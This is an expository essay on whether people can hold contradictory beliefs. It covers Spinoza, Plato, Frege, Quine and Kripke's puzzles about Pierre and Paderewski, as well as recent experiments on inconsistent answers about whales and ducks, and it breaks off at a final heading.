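# Contradictory mental content and the attribution of inconsistent beliefs

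## What it means for a mental state to have contradictory content

A mental state has contradictory content when things could not possibly be the way the state represents them. Someone who believed that a certain figure was both square and circular would be in such a state. Philosophers have long asked whether anyone ever is in one. Plato concluded from conflicting desires that the soul has parts, and Spinoza, on one reading, denied that contradictory thoughts exist. The question also matters in practice because people often say things that cannot all be true, and anyone who wants to report what they believe has to choose between several different descriptions of them.

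### Content and attitude

Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the property of being about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the idea entered modern philosophy through Franz Brentano in the late nineteenth century, and it should not be confused with intending to do something. Intending is only one of many states that are about things, along with believing, hoping and loving. What a person thinks about need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not. The harder case is thinking about an object that could not have existed.

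A belief's content is what it represents as being so, and its attitude is the way the person holds that content. One person might believe that it is raining, while another hopes or fears the same thing. The content determines when the state is correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the person wants. On a dry day, the belief that it is raining is mistaken, while a farmer's desire for rain is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

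Perceptions, like beliefs, seem to have correctness conditions. If a red fish looks blue to you, your experience is inaccurate, because it would be accurate only if the fish were blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* says that the content of an experience is more like the contents of a newspaper story, which are the news in it, than the contents of a bucket. But Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that the sensory part of an experience is a raw feeling, and that only the accompanying judgement can be right or wrong. More recently, Charles Travis has argued that seeing just presents our surroundings to us, and that we make errors only when we take them to be a certain way. If either is right, a perception cannot have contradictory content, because it has no correctness conditions, and any contradiction must be in the judgement.

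### One state or several

A mind can be inconsistent in two ways, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. Barry (2019), in *Spinoza and the Logical Limits of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with examples of desire. A man who is torn about marriage wants to marry and also wants to stay single. Each desire could be satisfied alone, and he has no third desire to be married and single at once. Barry calls this multi-state inconsistency, which occurs when two or more states are each consistent but their contents conflict. In single-state inconsistency, the content of one state is itself inconsistent. For example, a woman who wants to walk round one of M. C. Escher's impossible staircases has a single desire that nothing could satisfy.

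The test is whether the person has a single state whose content combines the conflicting contents. It can be difficult to apply. Barry admits that the distinction presupposes some way of telling when a mind has formed a composite state and when it only has the components, and he leaves that notion intuitive. A man who says "I want to be married and I want to be single" expresses two desires, but his sentence does not show whether he also has a single desire to be both.

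The word "not" is a further source of confusion in descriptions of belief. Let p be the statement that it is raining, and let B(p) mean that Mara believes p. The descriptions below sound alike in conversation, but they require quite different things to be true of Mara.

| Description of Mara | Form | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| She does not believe that it is raining | not B(p) | Only that she lacks the belief; she may have no view |
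| She believes that it is not raining | B(not-p) | A belief, which is false if it rains |
| She believes that it is raining, and she also believes that it is not | B(p) and B(not-p) | Multi-state inconsistency |
| She believes that it is both raining and not raining | B(p and not-p) | Single-state inconsistency |
| She believes that it is raining and does not believe that it is raining | B(p) and not B(p) | Nothing could meet it: the description contradicts itself |

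Only the description in the last row is itself contradictory. In the two rows above it, Mara is described as having beliefs that cannot all be true. Whether anyone can have such beliefs is a question about minds, and it can't be settled by looking at the form of the description.

### What the law of non-contradiction rules out

The law of non-contradiction is that nothing can both have and lack the same property at the same time and in the same respect. Aristotle, who gave the classic defence of the law, seems to have thought that it also limits what people can believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*, his text arguably contains three versions of the law, about things, belief and assertion. The version about belief is that nobody can believe that the same thing both is and is not. This looks implausible as a claim about psychology, since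 most people have inconsistent beliefs, especially if we count the consequences of what they believe. Some readers therefore take Aristotle to mean that nobody can *rationally* believe a contradiction.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues that no one can believe a contradiction. Contrary attributes cannot belong to the same subject at the same time. An opinion that contradicts another opinion is contrary to it. So a man who believed the same thing to be and not to be would have two contrary opinions, and therefore contrary attributes, which is impossible. The weak point is the second step. Believing that it is raining excludes *not believing* that it is raining, but Aristotle has not shown that it excludes *believing that it is not raining*. The Stanford article makes the same objection, that he confuses the belief that not-p with the absence of the belief that p. Heraclitus, who apparently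 did assert contradictions, is the obvious counterexample. Aristotle replied that a man need not believe what he says, and this reply has outlasted the argument.

Barry says that the law of non-contradiction is a thesis about propositions and that no thesis about representation follows from it. If Mara believes a contradiction about the weather, that is a fact about Mara, and the weather itself can still be consistent. A theory of her mind can describe her contradictory beliefs without contradicting itself, just as a report can state that a witness gave contradictory evidence. Explosion, the classical rule that a contradiction implies every statement, would wreck a theory that asserted p and not-p, but not one that asserts only that Mara believes them.

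Features of a content do not automatically pass to the state that has it. Barry and Nally (2021), in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, give the example of thinking in the twenty-first century about the American Civil War, which took place in the nineteenth. Plato similarly remarked that knowledge of disease is not itself diseased. In the same way, a state with inconsistent content need not be impossible. This removes one objection to contradictory thoughts, but it gives no positive reason to believe in them. Some features may well carry over from content to state, and inconsistency could be one of them for some reason other than the law of non-contradiction.

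### Thoughts of square circles

Spinoza thought he had such a reason. He was departing from a tradition that treated contradictory thoughts as ordinary. For the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez, on Barry's account, a square circle is a "being of reason", something that exists only as an object of thought. Scholastic philosophers called self-contradictory things chimeras, and Suárez attributed them to the fertility of the intellect, which can unite parts that could never be combined in reality. He saw no error in this, because conceiving of a chimera does not involve judging that one exists. He seems to have held, however, that nobody can will an impossible object. If wanting counts as willing, the woman who wants to walk round Escher's staircase would have been a problem for Suárez, though a woman merely thinking of it would not.

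Descartes held that a clear and distinct perception guarantees its own truth and, since there are no true contradictions, that no such perception is contradictory. But most thinking falls short of that standard, and Descartes wrote that contradictions arise in our thought when we mistakenly join ideas that do not fit together. He also spoke freely of having the idea of a chimera. That word can mean just an imaginary beast, so Barry has to use one of Descartes's letters to argue that he knew the stricter sense, a thing with a contradictory nature.

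Spinoza's explicit denial comes in an early work, the *Metaphysical Thoughts*, where he wrote that a chimera is "nothing but a word" and that we can put a square circle into words but can neither imagine nor understand one. He did not explain why. Barry reconstructs the reason from the later *Ethics*, so the argument that follows is partly Barry's.

Spinoza rejects the bare conceiving that Suárez and Descartes had relied on. He holds that every idea already affirms something, so a contradictory idea would have to be a kind of false judgement. On his unusual theory of error, an idea is false only because something is missing from it. For example, we see the sun as about two hundred feet away. When we learn the true distance, the sun still looks near, but we are no longer in error, because we now know that its appearance reflects how our bodies respond to sunlight. Every false idea must be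 correctable in this way, since all ideas are true in God's mind, where nothing is missing. But no further information could correct an idea of the form "p and not-p", because the fault is in its form, so there is no such idea. This reasoning covers ideas that come through the body. Spinoza holds that ideas of the intellect are always true, and a true idea needs an object to agree with, which a square circle cannot provide. The essence of a square circle could not be that object either, because it would have to be a way that God's nature could be.

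A person can utter a contradiction and seem to mean it. Spinoza's example is "men are changed into beasts", which he took to describe an impossibility. The speaker has an idea of men and an idea of beasts, and perhaps one of change, but no idea that connects them. Barry calls the result a mental lump, more like a list than a thought. It may feel like a thought because the mind moves quickly back and forth between the items. Spinoza explained apparent feats of imagination similarly. He suggested that a man who claims to imagine that this burning candle is not burning has only remembered another candle that was unlit, and is ignoring the flame in front of him.

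Suárez would have answered that we discuss square circles without talking gibberish, so we must be thinking of something. On Barry's reading, Spinoza replies that the phrase is grammatical and each word in it has an idea behind it, which is enough to distinguish it from gibberish, but the combination does not. This is a good reply, but Barry acknowledges that it creates a problem. Spinoza often argues in the *Ethics* by drawing contradictions out of rival views, and if contradictions are only words, it is hard to say what a rival view contained.

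Few readers today will accept the premises about God, and without them the theory of error loses most of its support. People also seem to make mistakes that are more than omissions. But the burden of proof is still on anyone who attributes a single contradictory thought to a person. They should be able to say why it is not a list, an alternation between two thoughts, or words with no single thought behind them. The argument largely leaves multi-state inconsistency untouched. Barry suspects that Spinoza would have excluded it too, but leaves the question open.

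### Plato's divided soul

Plato was concerned with conflict between several states. Singpurwalla (2010) sets out his argument in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*. Socrates starts from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time. A man who stands still while waving his arms does not violate this principle, because one part of him moves and another does not. Wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, yet a thirsty man may long to drink and be unwilling to after reasoning about it. Socrates concludes that the soul has at least two elements, reason and appetite. Anger can oppose appetite, as when Leontius longs to stare at some corpses and is furious with himself for it. It can also oppose reason, as when Odysseus wants to punish his disloyal maids at once but judges that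 he should wait. Anger therefore belongs to a third element, spirit. Later in the *Republic*, Plato argues in the same way from belief, using the example of a stick that looks bent in water and straight out of it.

Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1966 that a person can have both desires but cannot satisfy both. This is again the distinction between content and attitude. The thirsty man cannot both drink and not drink, but the argument so far does not rule out an undivided soul that wants to do each.

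Barry and Nally try to defend Plato by appealing to how desires lead to action. They start from the supposition that anyone who wants to do something will do it, given the opportunity. A thirsty man who also wants not to drink will then drink if he has the opportunity to drink, and refrain if he has the opportunity to refrain. These two conditionals are consistent, but if he has both opportunities, as any man with a cup in front of him does, it follows that he will drink and will not drink. On this account, the contradiction comes from having the desires, whether or not the world could satisfy them. R. F. Stalley had already seen a difficulty, which is that a stronger desire can stop a weaker one from leading to action. Barry and Nally therefore add "other things being equal", and argue that Plato may treat the competing desire as an outside interference because we can form a complete conception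 of a soul that is simply thirsty. They concede that they have not defended the inference from capacities we can conceive separately to parts that really are separate.

The argument depends mostly on that step. In an actual thirsty man, the two desires interfere with each other, and he either drinks or doesn't, so no contradiction occurs. MacIntyre's objection therefore holds for ordinary conflict. Incompatible desires alone do not require us to divide a person's mind, though there may be other reasons to do so.

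### What attributions of content are for

Barry and Nally are surely right, though, to connect desires and beliefs with what people will do. We attribute contents to people mainly because of that connection. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. We infer that he now believes she will be there, and predict that he will stay away. If he does, the same belief and desire explain his absence. When desires compete, we also need to know their strengths. Someone who wants to lose weight, but wants ice cream more, will probably eat the ice cream.

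The different kinds of inconsistency are worth distinguishing because they lead us to expect different behavior. A man who wants to marry and also wants to stay single may waver, and whatever strengthens one desire or weakens the other may sway him. If he instead had one desire, to be both married and single at once, neither a wedding nor a broken engagement would satisfy it, and we might expect him to look for an arrangement that seemed to him to count as both. Similarly, if Mara merely lacks the belief that it is raining, she may look out of the window before she leaves, whereas if she believes that it is not raining, she will probably leave her umbrella at home. If she believes that it is both raining and not raining, she has reason both to take the umbrella and to leave it, and we cannot predict which she will do without knowing more about her, such as which half of the belief she will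 act on at the door.

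## Checking whether the contradiction lies in the thinker or in the description

Suppose a colleague reports that Mara believes Dr Shah will be in the office on Friday, and also believes that Dr Shah will be away that day. These beliefs cannot both be true. But Mara may have seen a notice about Dr Shah's absence, then met a woman called Priya at lunch who said she would be at her desk all week, without knowing that Priya is Dr Shah. The colleague knows this and uses one name where Mara would use two. Before attributing inconsistent beliefs to Mara, one should first find out whether she takes the world to be a way it could not be, or whether the inconsistency comes only from the wording of the report.

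### Frege's test

The standard tool for this comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the underlying problem in 1892, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*. If someone who understands two sentences can accept one while rejecting or doubting the other, the sentences differ in *sense*. Frege distinguished a name's *reference*, the thing it stands for, from its sense, a way of thinking of that thing, or "mode of presentation". "Hesperus" named a bright body seen in the evening and "Phosphorus" named one seen in the morning, and both are Venus. Before astronomers discovered this, a person could accept "Hesperus is a planet" and reject "Phosphorus is a planet" while understanding both. The sentences therefore differ in sense, and the difference must come from the names. If the things people believe are senses, that person's two beliefs did not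 conflict. Tim Crane has since applied the test to perception.

The test needs some conditions. Someone who knows no German may be unsure whether two German sentences agree in truth value, but his uncertainty is not evidence about their senses. Accepting a sentence on Monday and rejecting it on Tuesday doesn't count either, since the person may have changed his mind. Someone who accepts "Jones is a doctor" but not "Jones is a physician" either doesn't fully understand one of the words or would correct himself if he thought about it.

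When we use the test, we also assume that the person is too rational to accept and reject the same content at once. All interpretation involves some such charity, and it usually does no harm, but it means that the test cannot show that anyone is consistent. If a man did believe and disbelieve one content, and we applied the test mechanically, we would credit him with two senses and miss the contradiction. So we need separate evidence that he thinks of the thing in two ways. For instance, he might ask whether the evening star and the morning star are the same body, or be surprised to learn that they are.

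### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

Quine's (1956) *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* describes a man called Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph does not know that both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Anyone who says Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy has to explain why Ralph will sincerely say that Bernard J. Ortcutt is not a spy.

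Frege's test removes the apparent contradiction. Ralph understands both "The man in the brown hat is a spy" and "The man seen at the beach is a spy", but he accepts the first and rejects the second, so the two sentences differ in sense. He believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and that the man seen at the beach is not. Both beliefs would be true if there were two men, and Ralph is mistaken in thinking there are two.

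Quine disliked senses, calling such things "creatures of darkness", and preferred to distinguish two kinds of belief report. A *notional* report relates Ralph to a whole proposition, such as that the man in the brown hat is a spy, and replacing the description with another that fits the same man can make the report false. A *relational* report relates Ralph to a property and a man, as when Ralph believes being a spy *of* Ortcutt, and it stays true however we pick Ortcutt out. We need relational reports because most of us believe that there are spies, but few believe of any particular person that he is one.

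In relational terms, Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine accepted both reports but denied that accepting them amounts to attributing contradictory beliefs to Ralph. For that, Ralph would have to believe of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy, and Quine did not let us infer this from the two separate reports. This seems right, because a relational report leaves out how the believer thinks of the person, and we need to know that before we can call him inconsistent.

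### Pierre's two assents

Names are harder than descriptions. We can easily imagine two men, one in a brown hat and one at the beach, but it is hard to say what it would mean for Cicero and Tully to be two men, since both names refer to one Roman orator. On John Stuart Mill's view, a name only stands for its bearer, so "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" have the same content. If Jones does not know that Cicero is Tully, he may accept both "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was not bald", and on Mill's view he then has contradictory beliefs. Many philosophers thought this verdict unfair and concluded that names must have senses as well as bearers. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) replied that the same verdict follows without Mill's view, from principles we all use to report beliefs.

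One is the disquotational principle. If a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then he believes that p. ("Sincerely" rules out lying and acting, and "on reflection" rules out slips.) Kripke assumes a matching principle for French. The other is the principle of translation. If a sentence is true in one language, then any translation of it into another language is true in that other language.

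Pierre grows up in France speaking only French and hears wonderful things about a distant city called "Londres". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where he picks up English from his neighbours without ever translating it into French. He takes it for granted that the city he now lives in is not the one he used to hear about. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
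2. By the French disquotational principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By the principle of translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
5. By the English disquotational principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

So Pierre has contradictory beliefs. But he may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass, and logic cannot help him here because he doesn't know that Londres is London. Kripke illustrates this with a variant in which Pierre, while in France, had said only that if New York is pretty, so is Londres. Pierre now seems to believe that if New York is pretty, London is, and that London is not pretty. It follows that New York is not pretty, but Pierre cannot draw that conclusion, and he would be committing a fallacy if he did.

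Denying Pierre either belief creates difficulties. If he no longer believes that London is pretty, he must have changed his mind since leaving France, yet he stands by everything he ever said in French. If we deny that he believes London is not pretty, we treat him differently from neighbours who say the same things in the same words. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and all his memories of France. Pierre would then be just like his neighbours, and we would have to credit him with their belief about London. But destroying memories surely cannot give a man a new belief, so he must have had it before the shock. Denying him both beliefs would raise both sets of difficulties.

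Kripke also considers a stronger disquotational principle, on which a speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "p" *if and only if* he believes that p. Pierre has no disposition to assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. But his assent in French implies that he does. The contradiction is now in our account of Pierre rather than in his beliefs, and, like the description of Mara, nothing could satisfy that account. Some step in the argument must therefore be wrong. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Salmon rejects the inference from not assenting to not believing. He keeps the inference from assenting to believing, which he regards as virtually true by definition. This choice is sensible, because a person can believe something and fail to recognise it when somebody puts it in unfamiliar words.

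### Why better descriptions do not help

Kripke points out that the puzzle about Pierre can arise even if he associates the same description with "Londres" and "London". Treating him like Ralph, and saying that he thinks the city he read about is pretty and the city he lives in is not, therefore does not remove the puzzle. Most people who have heard of Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann could say only that each was a leading physicist, yet they can still wonder whether they were two people or one. Pierre might even attach the same uniquely identifying description to both names, as the capital of England and the site of Buckingham Palace, if he supposed that "England" and "Angleterre" were different countries with different palaces. Describing those countries in more detail would raise the same problem unless the descriptions contained no names and no words like "rabbit" or "beech", since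 a man who learned "lapin" in France and "rabbit" in England could think the words referred to two similar species.

The same problem arises without translation. Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". On another occasion he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. He has a low opinion of politicians' musical abilities, so he assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". He supposes that two men had the same name, but the pianist was the prime minister. The disquotational principle alone is enough to attribute contradictory beliefs to Peter, even though only one name is involved.

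Someone might object that Peter uses the name ambiguously, so we should not repeat it as if he meant what we mean by it. Kripke answers that this restates the problem. Before Peter heard of the politician, he used "Paderewski" like anyone else who knew only of the pianist. If we ignored that earlier use, his later use would be like that of anyone who knew only of the politician.

Kripke offers no solution, but he grants that we can describe Pierre completely without contradiction. Pierre thinks that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not, and he does not realise that they are the same city. Kripke objects that this description does not settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. But his concession matters more than his objection for deciding whether Pierre is inconsistent. We can use the description to predict what Pierre will do (he may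 well save up for a holiday in "Londres"), and no part of it conflicts with another.

The same thing can happen with desires. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, has Pierre read a French book that makes him want to visit London and an English one that makes him want not to. Pierre is unlike the man who wants to marry and also wants to stay single, because that man knows he cannot have both.

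### The main replies

Laurier argues that Kripke's cases are only variants of Quine's problem or of an older puzzle about synonyms. If Pierre's case is like Ralph's, the relational reports are true, and no further explanation is needed. But Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, describes a case in which people in France told Pierre that Père Noël brings presents to all the children, and people in England told him that Father Christmas brings them only to the good ones. Pierre concludes that good children get double. Neither Père Noël nor Father Christmas exists, so there is nobody for these beliefs to be about, and relational belief cannot be the whole answer.

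A follower of Frege can say that the contents are more fine-grained than the names suggest. Descriptions will not distinguish them, but mental files, which many philosophers now discuss, might. A mental file is a store of information that the thinker takes to be about one thing. Pierre has two files on London, and Peter has two on Paderewski, both labelled with the same name. Two files can be distinct even if they contain the same information, which deals with the case in which Pierre attaches one description to both names. Balaguer (2005), in *Indexical propositions and de re belief ascriptions*, likewise claims that a Fregean view can solve both the London and the Paderewski puzzles.

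Files help explain why Pierre does not notice a conflict, but they are less useful for saying what he and his neighbour agree about. If his two files give him two contents, it is unclear which of them his neighbour has when she says that London is not pretty. Kripke raises a version of this difficulty against private senses. Unless we can say when two people's senses are the same, we cannot say when a translation of one person's words into another's is correct.

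In *Illogical Belief* (1989), Salmon follows Mill in holding that the content of a belief about London involves just London, not the ways a person thinks of it. He treats believing as a relation between a person and a proposition that holds by way of a *guise* under which the person takes the proposition. A person believes a proposition if they agree to it under *some* guise by which they are familiar with it. They withhold belief from it if there is some such guise under which they do not agree to it. So a person can believe a proposition and withhold belief from it at the same time, under different guises.

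It follows that Pierre does have contradictory beliefs, under different guises, and is still perfectly rational. It also follows that Lois Lane, who knows Superman both as a hero and as the dull reporter Clark Kent, believes that Clark Kent is Superman, because she agrees to that proposition when someone puts it to her as "Superman is Superman". Salmon explains why nobody talks like this partly by a custom of using belief reports to convey the guise as well as the proposition, although the guise isn't part of the report's literal meaning. He also stipulates that a fully rational person with conflicting attitudes to a proposition must have two guises for it. The stipulation has the same weakness as Frege's test, since it guarantees a second guise for anyone we have already decided to call rational.

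Salmon and the Fregean hardly disagree about Pierre himself. Both think he has two ways of thinking of London, but they differ over whether to count these as part of the content. The claim that someone has contradictory beliefs can therefore be much less damaging when one writer makes it than when another does. Some defenders of the claim make it sound more ordinary than it is. Goldstein (2009), in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, describes the popular response that a person may hold beliefs whose conflict only a Sherlock Holmes could work out, and is not irrational for missing it. But Holmes could deduce that conflict from the person's beliefs alone, whereas in Pierre's case he would need outside evidence, such as a map.

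Lewis accepts that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" are both true, and that Pierre is consistent. He rejects the assumption that the words after "believes that" express the proposition that Pierre believes. His argument uses a possible world, a complete way things could have been, in which the English beautified Bristol and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French called it "Londres" and praised it, and Pierre heard them. London decayed into slums, and Pierre ended up there. If someone convinced Pierre that he lived in this world, nothing about it would surprise him, except perhaps that he had been right about everything. But London is not pretty in this world, so Pierre does not believe the proposition that London is pretty, taken as a claim about the actual city, even though the report "Pierre believes that London is pretty"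 is true. Lewis finds a similar world for the proposition that London is not pretty.

One might object that the imagined world cannot fit Pierre's beliefs, because he believes that London is pretty and in that world it is not. Lewis replies that this depends on what we want contents for. If they describe only what is in Pierre's head, the imagined world fits them. If they also describe his relations to the city outside, then his skill in logic gives him no way to detect a conflict among them, so there is no puzzle about how a good logician could miss it. Lewis admits that he has no positive account of how belief reports work, but his argument does not depend on one. It gives us a practical test for consistency, which is to look for a possible world that would leave the thinker unsurprised. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* goes further than Lewis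 and denies that we are justified in ascribing either belief to Pierre. This raises Kripke's question again of what became of the belief Pierre had in France.

Ruth Barcan Marcus made a more radical proposal in the early 1980s. She held that nobody can believe what is impossible, just as nobody can know what is false. If something I claimed to know turns out to be false, I say that I was wrong to claim I knew it, not that I used to know it. Marcus thought that we should say the same about believing something that turns out to be impossible. She treated assent as only one sign of belief among others, such as how a person bets, so on her view a sincere speaker can be mistaken about whether he believes what he says.

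As it stands, Marcus's proposal does not remove either of the beliefs that Kripke derives, since London could be pretty or not pretty. It applies instead to the denial that London is Londres. On Kripke's view, a true identity between named things could not have been false, so Pierre's denial is impossible and, according to Marcus, he never believed it. But that denial explains why he is looking forward to seeing Londres. The proposal also rules out belief in false mathematics, which is equally impossible. Yet it is hard to explain why Frege and Quine each published a logical system that turned out to be inconsistent without supposing that they believed in it. Brown (1991), in *Believing the impossible*, warns that Marcus's argument, if it worked, would justify rejecting many ordinary belief reports. He concludes that it does not work, though he finds something important in it. Richard (2013),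 in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, reviews her arguments without endorsing them either. We should keep her point that assent is not the same as belief, but not the rule that an impossible content cannot be believed.

### A check to apply

The practical question about Pierre is whether he could find his mistake just by thinking or would have to learn something new. We can answer this question for anyone else by stating the conflicting beliefs in the person's own terms and asking whether they take themselves to be thinking of one thing or two. In the table, *a* and *b* stand for two ways of thinking of the same thing.

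| What the person accepts | Could it all be true, as they think of it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *a* is pretty; *b* is not pretty; no belief that *a* is *b* | Yes, if there were two things | The conflict vanishes |
| *a* is pretty; *b* is not pretty; *a* is *b* | No | The conflict remains, among three beliefs |
| *a* is pretty; *a* is not pretty | No | The conflict remains, between two beliefs |

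Ralph, Jones, Pierre and Peter all belong in the top row. We cannot tell where a person belongs from their words alone. Peter uses one name for what he takes to be two men, whereas someone who says "doctor" in one sentence and "physician" in the next is normally using one concept twice. We also need to check the predicate, because a person who calls London pretty and then not pretty may mean its parks the first time and its traffic the second.

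The evidence for two ways of thinking should also include more than the conflict we are trying to explain away. Mara's colleague could ask her whether Priya is Dr Shah. If Mara says she had no idea, and at once wonders which of her beliefs about Friday is wrong, she was not being inconsistent before. If she says she already knew, and still expects Dr Shah to be both in and away on Friday, distinguishing the names will not explain away the inconsistency.

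## Testing whether people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time

Suppose Mara does know that Priya is Dr Shah. On Monday she says that Dr Shah will be in the office on Friday, and on Tuesday she says that Dr Shah will be away. She may have inconsistent beliefs, but her answers could have other explanations. She may have been guessing both times. Someone may have told her on Monday night that Dr Shah's plans had changed. She may have counted working from home as being "in the office" on one day but not the other. Or she may not have meant what she said. The same explanations are possible whenever people in a psychological study give conflicting answers, and researchers, unlike Mara's colleague, usually can't go back and ask.

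Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, knew of no earlier systematic demonstration that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time, and some well-known results do not demonstrate it. People asked twice to estimate what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States give different answers, but hardly anyone knows the figure, and a guess is not obviously a belief. Some people explain disease by both microbes and witchcraft, but they may apply the explanations to different cases, or combine them by supposing that a witch sent the microbes.

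Sommer and Lombrozo therefore propose three criteria. The same person must give inconsistent answers without a chance to learn anything new in between. The answers must plausibly express the person's beliefs, not guesses. And the person must acknowledge the inconsistency, because someone who had read a question in an unexpected way would have no inconsistency to acknowledge. This last requirement is strict, since people can be inconsistent without ever noticing, but it resembles the question we asked about Pierre, who could not find his mistake just by thinking. If people can find theirs by looking at their own answers, the conflict was in what they believed.

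### Whales and hair

The experiments use sets of three questions. One set asks:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Many people will be inclined to answer no, yes and yes. Any two of these answers could be true together, but not all three, so this is multi-state inconsistency spread over three beliefs. Another set has three questions: in which month does Congress certify the presidential vote, on what date did protesters storm the US Capitol in 2021, and what official event did they interrupt? Someone may know the date and the event and still give the wrong month.

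In their first study, Sommer and Lombrozo gave 500 American adults one of four such sets. Some participants saw the questions in the order above, which the experimenters call opaque because nothing has yet reminded participants of what they know about mammals. Others saw the same questions in reverse order. Every question had an "I don't know" option to discourage guessing, and the experimenters counted anyone who chose it as consistent.

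In the opaque order, 20.5% of people gave an inconsistent set of answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Only 27% and 39%, respectively, gave answers that were both consistent and correct. Nobody received any new facts, so the difference must come from what people had in mind when they reached each question. People who saw the reverse order still may not have had consistent beliefs all along, because someone who has just said that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals can work out the answer about whales on the spot.

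Everyone then saw all three questions again with their own answers and could pick any answers they wanted to change. 23% of the opaque group and 10.7% of the other group did so. Of these people, 69.9% picked an answer that was responsible for an inconsistency. This shows that they had found a source of inconsistency, but because they did not have to give a new answer, the result doesn't show whether they would have resolved it.

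### Ducks and eggs

A change of interpretation could still produce all of this. For example, Sommer and Lombrozo designed a set of questions for their second study about whether all ducks lay eggs, then whether male ducks do, and finally whether a male duck is a duck.

Someone who answers yes, no and yes probably took the first question to be about species of duck, and noticed only at the second that it could be about individual birds. That person's beliefs about ducks never conflicted, even though the answers look inconsistent. People who have trouble with the whale questions may also be changing how they interpret the questions.

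The second study had 274 participants. Each answered one whale-type set of questions and one duck-type set, both in the opaque order, and could then revise their answers. This time the experimenters also asked participants why they had changed or kept their answers. People who changed an answer could say that it had been wrong, or that they now understood the question differently. People who kept their answers could say that the answers were inconsistent but they did not know what to do about it, or that all the answers were correct on some reading of the questions.

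| | Whale-type sets | Duck-type sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of the inconsistent, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of the inconsistent, blamed their reading of the question | 56% | 87% |

When inconsistent people revised their answers, they almost always moved towards consistency on both kinds of question (97% and 92%), so the experimenters learned little from the revisions themselves. They learned more from the reasons. Hardly anyone thought they had made a mistake about the facts in the duck questions, but a large minority did in the whale questions.

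But more than half of the inconsistent people still attributed the inconsistency to how they had read the whale-type questions. Some may have been right, since "all mammals have hair" can loosely mean that hair is typical of mammals, much as "all ducks lay eggs" is a loose claim about ducks. Others may just have preferred not to admit a mistake, and they could easily avoid doing so by choosing this explanation on the questionnaire.

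Only 8% of the participants, or about 22 people, gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise, and blamed the answers themselves. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate for their sample. It shows that such people exist, but not how much inconsistency there is in people's beliefs generally, since the experimenters picked questions that they expected to produce inconsistent answers.

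### Beliefs that do not come to mind together

Nobody has much at stake in whether whales have hair, so wishful thinking and political loyalty are unlikely to explain why people hold these three beliefs about whales. Sommer and Lombrozo think no special reason is needed. They follow a 2023 proposal by Sommer and others, who treat inconsistency as normal and consistency as what needs explaining. Nobody could compare every belief with every other. According to the accessibility hypothesis, people compare and correct only beliefs that are accessible in memory at the same time.

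Someone asked whether whales have hair may picture a smooth grey flank, and the same person may think of dogs and horses when asked whether mammals have hair. Each question brings to mind what is needed to answer it, so a person can go for years without considering the two thoughts together. When both appear on the screen at the end of the experiment, many people notice the conflict and want to remove it.

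The main rival view is that people store beliefs in separate compartments and check for consistency only within each one. Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that it fits their results. If each compartment covers a topic, the three questions about whales and mammals should fall into the same one. If each compartment holds a single statement, it is unclear what the compartments would explain. Sommer and Lombrozo grant that theories of this kind are too undeveloped to yield clear predictions about whales, and they leave the matter open.

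Bringing beliefs together may not be enough to make people correct them. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev studied whether people revise conflicting beliefs when the conflict is pointed out but no new data are supplied. The 575 participants expressed inconsistent beliefs from one stage of the experiment to the next, but did not spontaneously revise them. Sommer and Lombrozo's participants could see all their answers and were explicitly invited to change any they liked. This gave them considerable help, and may also have hinted that something was wrong.

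A philosopher might object that these people did not have three beliefs, only dispositions to answer three questions in certain ways, and that they may never have thought about whale hair before. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that their questions mostly reveal dispositional beliefs, which a person need not be thinking about at the time. They reply that the dispositions existed together within a few minutes, and that people who revised their answers briefly had the conflicting beliefs in mind. The reply seems good enough. Most beliefs are dispositional, and if only current thoughts counted as beliefs, Mara would stop believing that Dr Shah was away as soon as she thought about something else. Even someone who formed a belief about whales only when the question appeared held it from then on, and it conflicted with what they knew about mammals.

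### Dead and alive
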